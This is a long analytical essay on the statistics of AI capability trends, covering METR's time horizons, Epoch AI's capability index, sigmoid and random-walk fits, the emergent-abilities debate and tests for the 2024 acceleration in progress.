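METR's original line had an R² of 0.98, but a random walk regressed on time also tends to give a high R². In 1984, Charles Nelson and Heejoon Kang fitted straight lines to simulated random walks with no drift. The average R² was about 0.44, however long the series. A line can fit this well without any trend because a random walk usually ends up some distance from where it began.

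A random walk has a much higher R² when it has drift. Let b be the average gain from one record-setting model to the next and K the typical size of the shocks, both in doublings. For 15 equally spaced values, the steady gain contributes 280b² to the total variation around the mean. If the shocks are permanent, as in a random walk, a fitted line leaves 14.7K² of variation unexplained on average. If each shock affects only one model, as with a fixed trend, it leaves 13K². An R² of 0.98 therefore corresponds to shocks of about 0.63b in the first case and 0.66b in the second. These sizes are too close for us to tell from the R² which process produced the data.

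METR's R² is still evidence of growth, since a random walk without drift would rarely reach 0.98. But few people doubt that the horizons have grown. The open questions are whether shocks fade and whether the line is straight.

Nobody seems to have published a unit-root test on METR's data. With 11 to 17 records at irregular intervals, such a test would have little power. Measurement errors also make a Dickey–Fuller test reject a unit root too often, and METR's margins of error are large. If the true horizons follow a random walk and METR overestimates one of them, the next model will seem to fall back towards the trend line, although only the measurement error has disappeared.

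The shape of the trend is no easier to establish. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted a full item response model to the January 2026 data, with a separate difficulty for each task, and let ability follow one of four paths over time. One was a straight line, which amounts to exponential growth of the horizon. Two allowed the growth rate to rise, and the fourth levelled off at a ceiling. All four predicted held-out results about equally well. Moss also tried a fifth path, which becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data barely changed the range assumed for that date at the outset.

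A METR researcher objected that results going back to 2019 would favour the straight line and a slightly accelerating curve. Moss added the older models and still found that the four curves fitted almost equally well, although the longer series had a kink that none of them fitted well. Assuming exponential growth, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The growth rate over the period is therefore fairly well known, but not the shape of the curve.

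Later measurements test a trend better than a close fit to past data does, as they did for technology prices. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours. Cotra calculated that growth at the average rate of 2019 to 2025 would bring it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By 20 November it was about 40 hours, measured on a new collection of tasks. The long-run trend correctly predicted an increase, but its estimate was too low by about one doubling.

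### A rival curve with a ceiling

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani made the most detailed case for a slowdown in February 2026. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* they fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 record-setting models:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The curve is almost exponential well before the inflection point and rises more and more slowly after it. Ge and colleagues found the best fit with an inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, and concluded that a plateau was at least plausible.

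Under the formula, the plateau would be twice the curve's value at the inflection, where the bracket is zero and σ is one half. OpenAI's o3, released in April, before the inflection, had a horizon of 94 minutes on the old tasks, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, after it, had one of 109. The curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes at the inflection, which implies a plateau of about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

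METR had already measured a horizon longer than the 200-minute ceiling. Its January 2026 tables put Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, at 289 minutes on the old tasks, although the interval included 200. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours. That estimate used the new tasks, which gave higher figures for recent models, but raising the ceiling by 55%, to match the largest upward revision, would bring it to only a little over five hours, far below GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week.

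The data could not have located a ceiling in advance, because a ceiling has almost no visible effect on a sigmoid until the horizon is within a factor of ten of it. The sigmoid's growth rate is δ₁(1 − h/γ), where δ₁ is the original exponential rate, h is the horizon and γ is the ceiling. The rate is 99% of δ₁ when the horizon is 1% of the ceiling, 90% when it is 10%, and half at the inflection point. Results from the later models rule out a plateau at three hours, but they would look the same whether the horizon levels off at ten years of human work or never.

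The choice of error measure explains why Ge and colleagues found an inflection in the past when METR, fitting the same kind of curve, had found one far in the future. METR measured errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a prediction of half the true value counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so predicting 2 minutes instead of 4 adds 4 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting 86 instead of 172 adds almost 7,400. The shape of their curve therefore depends mostly on the few models from 2025 and hardly at all on those from the first five years.

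The same problem affects their comparison of five fitted curves, since each type of fit pursued a different goal:

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Error in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, sigmoids | Likelihood of passes and fails | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Error in log horizon | 340 | 18 minutes |
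| Base and reasoning, splines | Likelihood of passes and fails | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, exponentials | Likelihood of passes and fails | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The table ranks all five by squared error in minutes, but only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise that error. The comparison doesn't include an exponential fitted the same way, which could not have done worse than METR's 340 and would probably have done better. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters to METR's two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and describe their work as an alternative hypothesis, not a rebuttal.

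Three of the curves in the table come from a second model, which divides ability into two parts:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part stands for ordinary training, and the reasoning part for training a model to work through a problem before it answers. Each follows its own curve over time, and the reasoning part is zero for models without such training. When both curves are sigmoids, the base part reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning part was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, the horizon kept growing fast because reasoning became the main source of growth just as base ability levelled off, and growth will stall unless there is another breakthrough.

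Ge and colleagues support this with a theorem about a simplified version, a product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection, each factor grows roughly like eˣ, so the product grows like eᵏˣ. Once j factors have levelled off, the growth rate drops to about k − j, and after the last inflection growth stops. The theorem is correct, but it means that the growth rate can only fall, because the logarithm of a sigmoid bends downwards everywhere and so does a sum of such logarithms. METR's doubling times, however, became shorter in later periods. The model with base and reasoning parts can reproduce that only because its reasoning term starts from zero, a feature the theorem leaves out.

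Its ceiling can also be estimated. In June 2026 the reasoning part would have been at half its maximum and the base part at more than half, so the horizon could grow at most fourfold after that. The projection closely matched METR's seven-month line until early July 2026, when that line was at roughly six hours. The ceiling would therefore be below about 24 hours, or three working days, which GPT-6 Astra has also passed. Ge and colleagues could reply that 2026 brought another breakthrough, but the model cannot predict when breakthroughs happen, so it explains past growth but cannot forecast a plateau.

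### Where human time and difficulty part

METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that longer tasks not be easier. METR had also tried splines, without much success, but had fitted a separate one for each AI. Nguyen and Fithian used a single spline for all 26 AIs, which left far fewer quantities to estimate.

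Their more elaborate model also gives each task its own difficulty, partly shared with other tasks in its family, and accounts for the correlation between repeated runs on the same task. If runs were independent, METR's logistic curve would imply that an AI passes all its runs on a task or fails them all in about 60% of cases. The actual share is 83%, so eight runs on one task contain much less information than eight runs on different tasks.

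To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group by fitting the models to the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both of their models beat the best version of METR's logistic curve on all 12.

The improvement came mainly from AIs about as strong as GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. These horizons lie in the nearly flat part of the spline, from 2 to 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability, or a small error in measuring it, can move an AI's horizon across most of the range. For several of these AIs, the new horizon is outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

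The growth remains exponential despite all this. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After they rescaled the axis, these estimates matched METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, a closer match than their own horizons gave. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

The roughly straight-line relation between time and difficulty could also change for tasks beyond the current range of 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why it should continue. If tasks of one to five days turned out to be about equally hard for an AI, horizons would rise quickly through that range with little gain in ability, and if difficulty rose steeply there, horizons would seem to stall. METR's November 2026 update has moved into this range, so a change in the doubling time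 among its longest horizons could come from the tasks rather than the AI models.

### Errors in the human times

METR calculates its margins of error as if each task's human time were known exactly, although that time often comes from one or two people. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of the true time, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. These errors inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too long. Similarly, the students with the top marks in an exam include many who had a lucky day.

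When METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, recent horizons fell by 10 to 15%. It also added artificial errors of increasing size to the times, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no errors. This suggested a reduction of about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. In the calculation with GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, a 60% cut to the later horizon would lengthen the doubling time from 138 days to 166, still well short of the original seven months.

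On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that included this uncertainty in the estimates of the horizons and the trend. The doubling time changed little, but the intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR averages only the times of people who finished, so the recorded times are too short if those who gave up would have needed longer.

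METR's harder tasks may have gone to stronger engineers. This is the one bias that ErnestScribbler could not test, and it could have a larger effect on the trend. If the people who did the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the short ones would have, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would be 24 hours by the standard used for GPT-4. There would then have been 8.7 doublings since March 2023 instead of 7.7, and the doubling time would be 122 days. This bias would make METR's estimate of the pace of progress too low, whereas the overestimated lengths of the longest tasks would make it too high. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to measure the effect of stronger engineers.

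## How units shape benchmark curves and capability indices

On Epoch AI's chart of the ECI, the best models climb in a nearly straight line. On an ordinary axis, METR's time horizons for many of the same models curve steeply upwards. One chart suggests steady improvement and the other an explosion, yet the two measures mostly agree about the models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared METR's horizons with its own capability score C, an early version of the ECI, and found a good fit (R² = 0.85) with the formula

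horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Equal gains in C therefore multiply the horizon by equal factors. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly doubling the horizon. Four such gains, from 130 to 150, would multiply it by about 16. The same progress can appear as a straight line on the ECI and an exponential in time horizons. It is less clear whether either unit shows the true shape of AI progress.

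### How the ECI is built

The ECI comes from item response theory, as METR's horizons do, but treats a whole benchmark as a single test question. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

score = σ(α(C − D))

σ is again the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its discrimination. Epoch AI has no outside measure of difficulty like METR's human working times, so it estimates the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations together from the scores.

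Discrimination determines how many points of capability a given rise in score is worth. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

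Most models have been tested on only a few of the benchmarks. The dataset in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with them. Suppose an old model scored 25% on ARC-AGI and a newer one scored 48%. According to the table, the newer model is five points ahead. If the newer model also scored 49% on WeirdML and a third model scored 59%, the third model is another five points ahead. That puts it ten points ahead of the old model, although those two have no benchmark in common.

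The index's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every discrimination would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. This choice doesn't change the shape of a trend, just as a warming trend has the same shape in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force the scores to rise steadily over time. The trend also doesn't depend on a handful of benchmarks. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* dropped random subsets of the benchmarks 100 times, the yearly gain in C mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the full set. But all of these fits used the same S-shaped curve.

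### Three shapes from one set of results

An example shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person one hour, and the best model of each year has the pass rate p in the second column. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), reverse the logistic function and give the capability scale that the ECI formula would use for this benchmark. The last column gives the time horizon h from the simplest version of METR's curve, p = h/(h + t), where the task length t is one hour.

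| Year | Pass rate | Log-odds | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −3 | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 12% | −2 | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 27% | −1 | 22 minutes |
| 4 | 50% | 0 | 1 hour |
| 5 | 73% | 1 | 2.7 hours |
| 6 | 88% | 2 | 7.4 hours |
| 7 | 95% | 3 | 20 hours |

The pass rate follows an S-curve, and its last four years alone look like a slowdown. The log-odds rise in a straight line. The time horizon grows exponentially, and its gain in year 7 is larger than all the earlier gains combined. All three columns contain the same information. If the pass rate had risen in a straight line instead, the log-odds and the time horizon would both have curved.

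### Lewis's argument about the vertical axis

Gregory Lewis, a contractor with the research organisation Forethought, argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no existing measure can settle which of these shapes is right. The words "linear", "exponential" and "accelerating" all compare the sizes of steps, so they need a scale on which equal distances stand for equal amounts. Exam marks usually lack such a scale, unlike temperature. Someone who gets six answers right out of ten is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better.

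Lewis points out that the ECI's apparently equal steps come from assuming a logistic curve. With α equal to 1, a rise in benchmark score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Benchmark scores can hardly test this assumption, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted them about as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864.

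Lewis thinks that replacing one reasonable curve with another would change the details of the ECI but not its broad trend. Assuming that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch, is more serious. Without that assumption, an analyst could stretch the upper part of the capability scale, bend the curves of the harder benchmarks to compensate, and predict exactly the same scores. The data would then establish the order of the models but not the distances between them. A change in the kind of benchmarks people build could also look like a change in the models, and Lewis suspects this happened with the speed-up of 2024.

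Time horizons have a real unit, but Lewis finds that they are close to an exponential function of the raw score. Each additional 6% of METR's tasks that a model completes corresponds to about one doubling of its time horizon. The figure would be almost the same, 5.9%, if the tasks were spread evenly over METR's range of task lengths, which spans nearly 17 doublings.

The remaining puzzle is why human working times range so widely. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with difficulty:

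time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

Each step up in difficulty then multiplies the time by the same factor, and a less able person takes a constant multiple of an abler person's time. Psychologists' models of response times often have this form. METR's engineers were also about ten times faster than its hired test-takers on tasks from METR's code. If Lewis is right, exponential growth in horizons could come from a steady climb in the difficulty of tasks AI can do, and would reflect how human task times grow with difficulty as much as how AI improves.

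Lewis accepts that the numbers fit either reading, but argues that treating capability as proportional to the horizon has implausible consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so on that view a single update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The choice of scale also matters for older models. By Lewis's calculation, the horizon grew about 30 times as much from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as it did from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the later gain was only about 1.6 times as large as the earlier one, and the paper notes that many people found the later jump less impressive. It suggests that intermediate releases had made GPT-5 less surprising, or that the data on GPT-3 were too sparse.

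Impressions are weak evidence, since people may simply have misjudged GPT-5. The point about the logistic curve is harder to answer. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain is in theory equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but the scores alone cannot show this. The suggestion about human time is plausible for people but may not hold for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian's nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes implies that equal multiples of human time are not always equal steps in difficulty for an AI.

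Better statistics would not remove Lewis's last objection, because even a perfect scale of the ability to answer benchmark questions would not measure general capability. Similarly, metres per second is an excellent unit for a footballer's sprint speed, but running 10% faster does not make a player 10% better at football.

### What survives a change of units

One reply is that working time is a natural unit with economic meaning. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and an hour was the same length in 2019 as in 2026. Lewis finds the link to economic value loose. While horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's estimates of AI's effect on programmers' productivity ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain. This is a good reason not to equate horizons with productivity, but a doubling of the horizon is still meaningful, just as sprint times are meaningful even if they are poorly linked to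 football results.

Lewis considers money the least bad unit because people care about it directly. But extrapolating a trend measured in money can still be unreliable. A reader of Lewis's essay noted that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing on its current trend, it would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

Many conclusions don't depend on a scale having equal intervals. Any rescaling that keeps higher values higher preserves the ranking of the models, the dates of new records, and the date a model first passed a given level. A smooth rescaling can turn a straight line into a gradual curve, but it cannot create or remove an abrupt change in slope. An uneven scale could still produce an abrupt change, for instance where the builders of an index joined easy benchmarks to hard ones.

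Forecasting a specific measure also doesn't require a true scale of capability. Suppose someone predicts when METR will report a time horizon of one month. Extending a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon gives the same date as extending the equivalent exponential in hours. The forecaster still has to choose which curve to extend, but can judge each curve by its past forecasting errors, as Farmer and Lafond did with technology prices.

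Lewis agrees that such forecasts are legitimate but warns that they can postpone the problem of units. If a forecaster says that a one-month horizon would transform the economy, the argument depends on that threshold, and the trend provides no evidence for it. The problem therefore matters little for predicting METR's next result but a great deal for predicting what that result will mean.

### Floors and ceilings

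Flattening pass rates like those in the example are a common source of false plateaus, such as the one o1 and o3 would produce on WinoGrande. Epoch AI points out that a hard benchmark has the same problem at the bottom, where a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's discrimination, a gain of five ECI points raises a model's score from 50% to 74%, but only from 95% to 98% or from 1% to 3%.

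The range of meaningful benchmark scores is often narrower than 0% to 100%. Random guessing averages 25% on four-option questions, and errors in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model whose score stays at 95% may already be answering every question correctly.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that questions of similar difficulty make a benchmark very sensitive over a narrow range of ability. Questions of widely varying difficulty cover a wider range, but the results are noisier because there are fewer questions at each level.

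To tell saturation from a real slowdown, an analyst can check harder benchmarks. If scores stall at 95% on an old test while they keep rising on newer ones, the old test has reached its ceiling. If they stall at 50% on many tests at once, saturation is an unlikely explanation. The ECI automates this comparison, but it also needs scores from the middle of the range, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its difficulty estimates are probably too high for the newest benchmarks, on which few models had done well.

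### The dispute over emergent abilities

A floor can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it. The paper plots scores against training compute instead of dates. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the reason, but Google's PaLM later did better than chance with a similar design and more compute.

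If abilities arrive this suddenly, a dangerous one could arrive without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, but the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At p = 25%, only one answer in a thousand is fully correct, so the model will usually score zero on a 100-question test.

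Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on longer answers jumped as model size increased, but when they rescored the same outputs by the number of symbols that would have to change to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities, partly because both measures are very common there. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image models, where researchers had not reported any, by choosing sufficiently harsh measures.

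Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, noting that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains and that a model's loss, which measures how much probability it gives to the correct answer, improved even while its accuracy stayed near chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers that could be partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too, since a model gets no credit unless it gives the correct option the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which is based on the probability given to the correct option.

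*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, argues that smooth measures can also mislead. A model that gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Someone who needs the sum cares whether it is exactly right, so they may experience the model's improvement as a jump. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and transliteration, on which performance jumped even under measures that give partial credit.

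Later experiments have found cases of both kinds. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step problems. Final scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute, then rose suddenly. A straight line fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted how the top five would do on every intermediate step and failed only on the last, which in the zodiac problems was a simple division. The study attributes this to small errors accumulating over the steps, much as in the p⁵ example.

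Berti and colleagues also describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of two sets of open models, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. Scores did not jump sharply with model size on any of the 12 benchmarks. This is evidence against a size threshold shared by all models, but pooling thousands of models would smooth over jumps at different sizes in different model families.

Other jumps remain under continuous measures. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large set of web text and found that models began to memorise them abruptly above a certain model size. The change was visible in the loss. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve at all below a minimum number of layers.

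Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, explain how jumps and smooth growth can coexist. They trained hundreds of small models at each size to add numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than those in the training data. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets their starting state and the order of their training data. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, models that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and models that had not. The share of models that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model per size will see a jump when one model fails and the next larger one happens to succeed.

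The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous error measure. They also appeared among 80 partly retrained copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The choice of units cannot explain the two clusters, because rescaling can narrow the gap between them but cannot move any models into it. The experiments used small or partly retrained models, since training a frontier model hundreds of times would cost far too much.

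A sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score is therefore poor evidence of a sudden change in the model, but some sudden changes are real. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends repeating the measurement with a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, and varying the prompts. It also recommends looking inside the model for signs of progress before the jump. A jump that remains after these checks is much better evidence of a sudden change in the model.

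### Charts of record-setting models

The trend lines for both the ECI and time horizons use record-setting models. This creates a selection effect, because a model is more likely to set a record if its measured score happens to be too high. Suppose developers release 100 equally capable models, one after another, and the typical error in an ECI score is two points. On average, about five of them will set a record, counting the first (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2). The last record will be about five points above the models' true level, so a chart of the record-setters would show progress even though there was none.

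This effect is far too small to produce the actual trend. The ECI record rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. Five points is four months of growth at that rate. In the example, about three fifths of the false rise would come within the first ten releases, so the effect matters most for short series.

Including only record-setting models can have a larger effect on quantities that are harder to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The reduction was about sixfold a year (range 1 to 50) among models with record capability, and about ninefold (range 3 to 40) among models with record algorithmic quality, meaning capability after an allowance for training compute. These ranges are very wide. Errors in the compute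 figures could contribute to the difference, because a model whose compute is underestimated will seem to have better algorithms and is more likely to count as a record.

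## The acceleration of 2024

A smooth change of scale cannot make a trend's slope jump, so a jump in slope is better evidence of a real change than the overall shape of a curve is. The best-known jump in AI data dates from 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that. The growth of METR's time horizons similarly sped up by 40% in October 2024.

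Epoch AI looked for a change in the ECI's trend using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the change, fitted two straight lines that met at each date, and kept the date with the smallest squared errors. It then repeated the procedure on random resamples of the data. The middle 90% of the resulting dates ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the middle 90% of the speed-ups ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

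### Testing for a break

Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit alone is no evidence of a break. The economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test in 1960. The analyst names a date in advance, fits the data with and without a break at that date, and calculates

F = [(R₁ − R₂)/q] ÷ [R₂/(n − k)]

R₁ is the sum of squared errors without the break, and R₂ is the sum with it. The break adds q parameters, for a total of k, and there are n data points. F is large if the break removes much more error than q useless parameters would.

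For Epoch AI's 17 records, R₁ is 237 and R₂ is 138. Because the two lines have to meet, the break adds one parameter, the change in slope, and F is about 10. If Epoch AI had chosen the break date in advance, any value above 4.6 would be significant at the 5% level, and a value of 10 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

However, Epoch AI chose the date by searching, and the largest of many F values tends to be high even when nothing has changed. With 20 unrelated dates and a false-alarm rate of 5% for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Donald Andrews worked out thresholds that bring it back to 5% in 1993. In a large sample where one coefficient may change at any point in the middle 70% of the series, the largest F has to exceed about 8.7, compared with 3.8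 for a known date. For joined lines through Epoch AI's 17 records, the threshold is roughly 8.6. The observed F still exceeds it, but the chance of getting an F that high without a break rises to about 3%.

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. Their procedure finds the best dates for one break, then for two, and so on, and stops when adding another break reduces the errors no more than searching for one would by chance. Analysts usually require each segment to contain at least 15% of the data. With 17 records, a segment could have only three points, too few to estimate a slope with any confidence.

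Epoch AI compared the two fits with information criteria, which add a penalty for each parameter to a measure of the remaining error, so lower scores are better. The penalty per parameter is 2 in the Akaike criterion (AIC) and the logarithm of the sample size, here 2.8, in the Bayesian one (BIC). Epoch AI counted the date of the break as a parameter, which partly accounts for the search for that date. The joined lines scored better on both criteria, with odds in their favor of 13.5 to 1 on AIC and 5.7 to 1 on BIC. They also scored better in 90% of resampled datasets on AIC and in about 80% on BIC.

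### Breaks and random walks

All these calculations assume that the data scatter independently around a fixed trend. In 1989 Perron showed that testing for breaks is closely tied to testing for unit roots. If an analyst fits a single line to a series that follows a fixed trend with one change in slope, the data will lie on one side of the line for a long stretch, then on the other. These stretches resemble the effects of shocks that don't fade, so a Dickey–Fuller test tends not to reject a unit root.

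Perron reanalysed the series in which Nelson and Plosser had found unit roots. He allowed for a sudden drop in the level of most series in 1929, and for a slowdown in the growth of postwar US output after the 1973 oil shock. With these breaks, he could reject a unit root for most of the series. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews objected in 1992 that Perron had picked the dates after seeing what happened. When they used a test that searched for the date, and raised the threshold for rejection to account for the search, they could no longer reject a unit root for several of those series.

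It is just as easy to find a break that isn't there. A random walk wanders up for a while and then down or sideways, and each stretch looks like a trend with its own slope. Luis Nunes, Chung-Ming Kuan and Paul Newbold showed in 1995 that a break test designed for stationary errors will almost always find a break in a long enough random walk, even though the underlying process never changed.

If we fit a single line to Epoch AI's data, the second to fifth records all lie above it, the next five all lie below it, and six of the last seven lie above it. A single break in the trend that the line ignores would produce this pattern, but so could a random walk with drift. If the ECI follows a random walk, the 3% figure is too low, but 17 unevenly spaced records are far too few to tell whether it does.

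Some evidence suggests that the April 2024 break is not purely an artifact of the method. A break produced by the method alone tends to fall near the middle of the data, so it should move when the analyst uses a different period. Epoch AI's data run from December 2021 to December 2025, with a midpoint in December 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used data from 2023 to November 2025, with a midpoint around June 2024, and also found a break in April 2024. With data going back to 2019, the paper still found a possible acceleration in mid-2024.

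### A speed-up or the end of a pause

Epoch AI's published scores are also enough to compare the joined lines with smooth growth. The table below compares four curves fitted to the same 17 records. Epoch AI calculated the scores for the single line and the joined lines.

| Curve | Remaining squared error | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single straight line | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Smooth acceleration (quadratic) | 180 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
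| Joined lines, corner in April 2024 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Constant slope with one pause | 89 | 36.1 | 39.4 |

The joined lines fit only slightly better than smooth acceleration, and the last curve fits much better than either. Its slope is 15.7 points a year except for a single setback between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. During those 352 days, the record rose by less than one point. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's time at the top of the ECI as a record run. On this reading, progress in 2024 returned to its earlier speed after stalling for about a year, rather than reaching a new one.

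The case for a pause depends almost entirely on the three oldest models in the data, Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG. They set the first three records in December 2021 and January 2022, though Gopher's counts as a record only because it came first. The record rose by almost 15 points in the 97 days from Gopher to GPT-3.5. But the intervals around the three models' scores are 27 to 33 points wide, and Epoch AI advises caution with all scores from before 2023. Without these models, two joined lines that bend in April 2024 have a squared error of 33, compared with 61 for the model with a pause and 216 for a single line. The slope of the joined lines more than triples at the bend, from about 4.5 to 16 points a year.

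Records clearly rose much faster after the spring of 2024 than in the year before. The factor of nearly two is less certain, because the earlier rate averages that slow year with a preceding burst that may be partly measurement error.

### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader study, which judged curves by how well they predicted later data. It used four measures of capability:

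- the ECI, with one GPT-3.5 result added to extend it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability built from individual questions in several benchmarks
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a line that could change slope once if BIC favoured it. The other five curved upwards: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. The time horizons were already in logarithms, so an exponential fit to them would mean that their growth rate itself grows exponentially.

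Epoch AI tested the curves by fitting them to the early part of each series and predicting the rest, then adding one observation and repeating the process. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the next six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly to account for how often models were released. One version contained only record-setting models, and another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, one by carrying the best score forward and the other by drawing a straight line between consecutive records.

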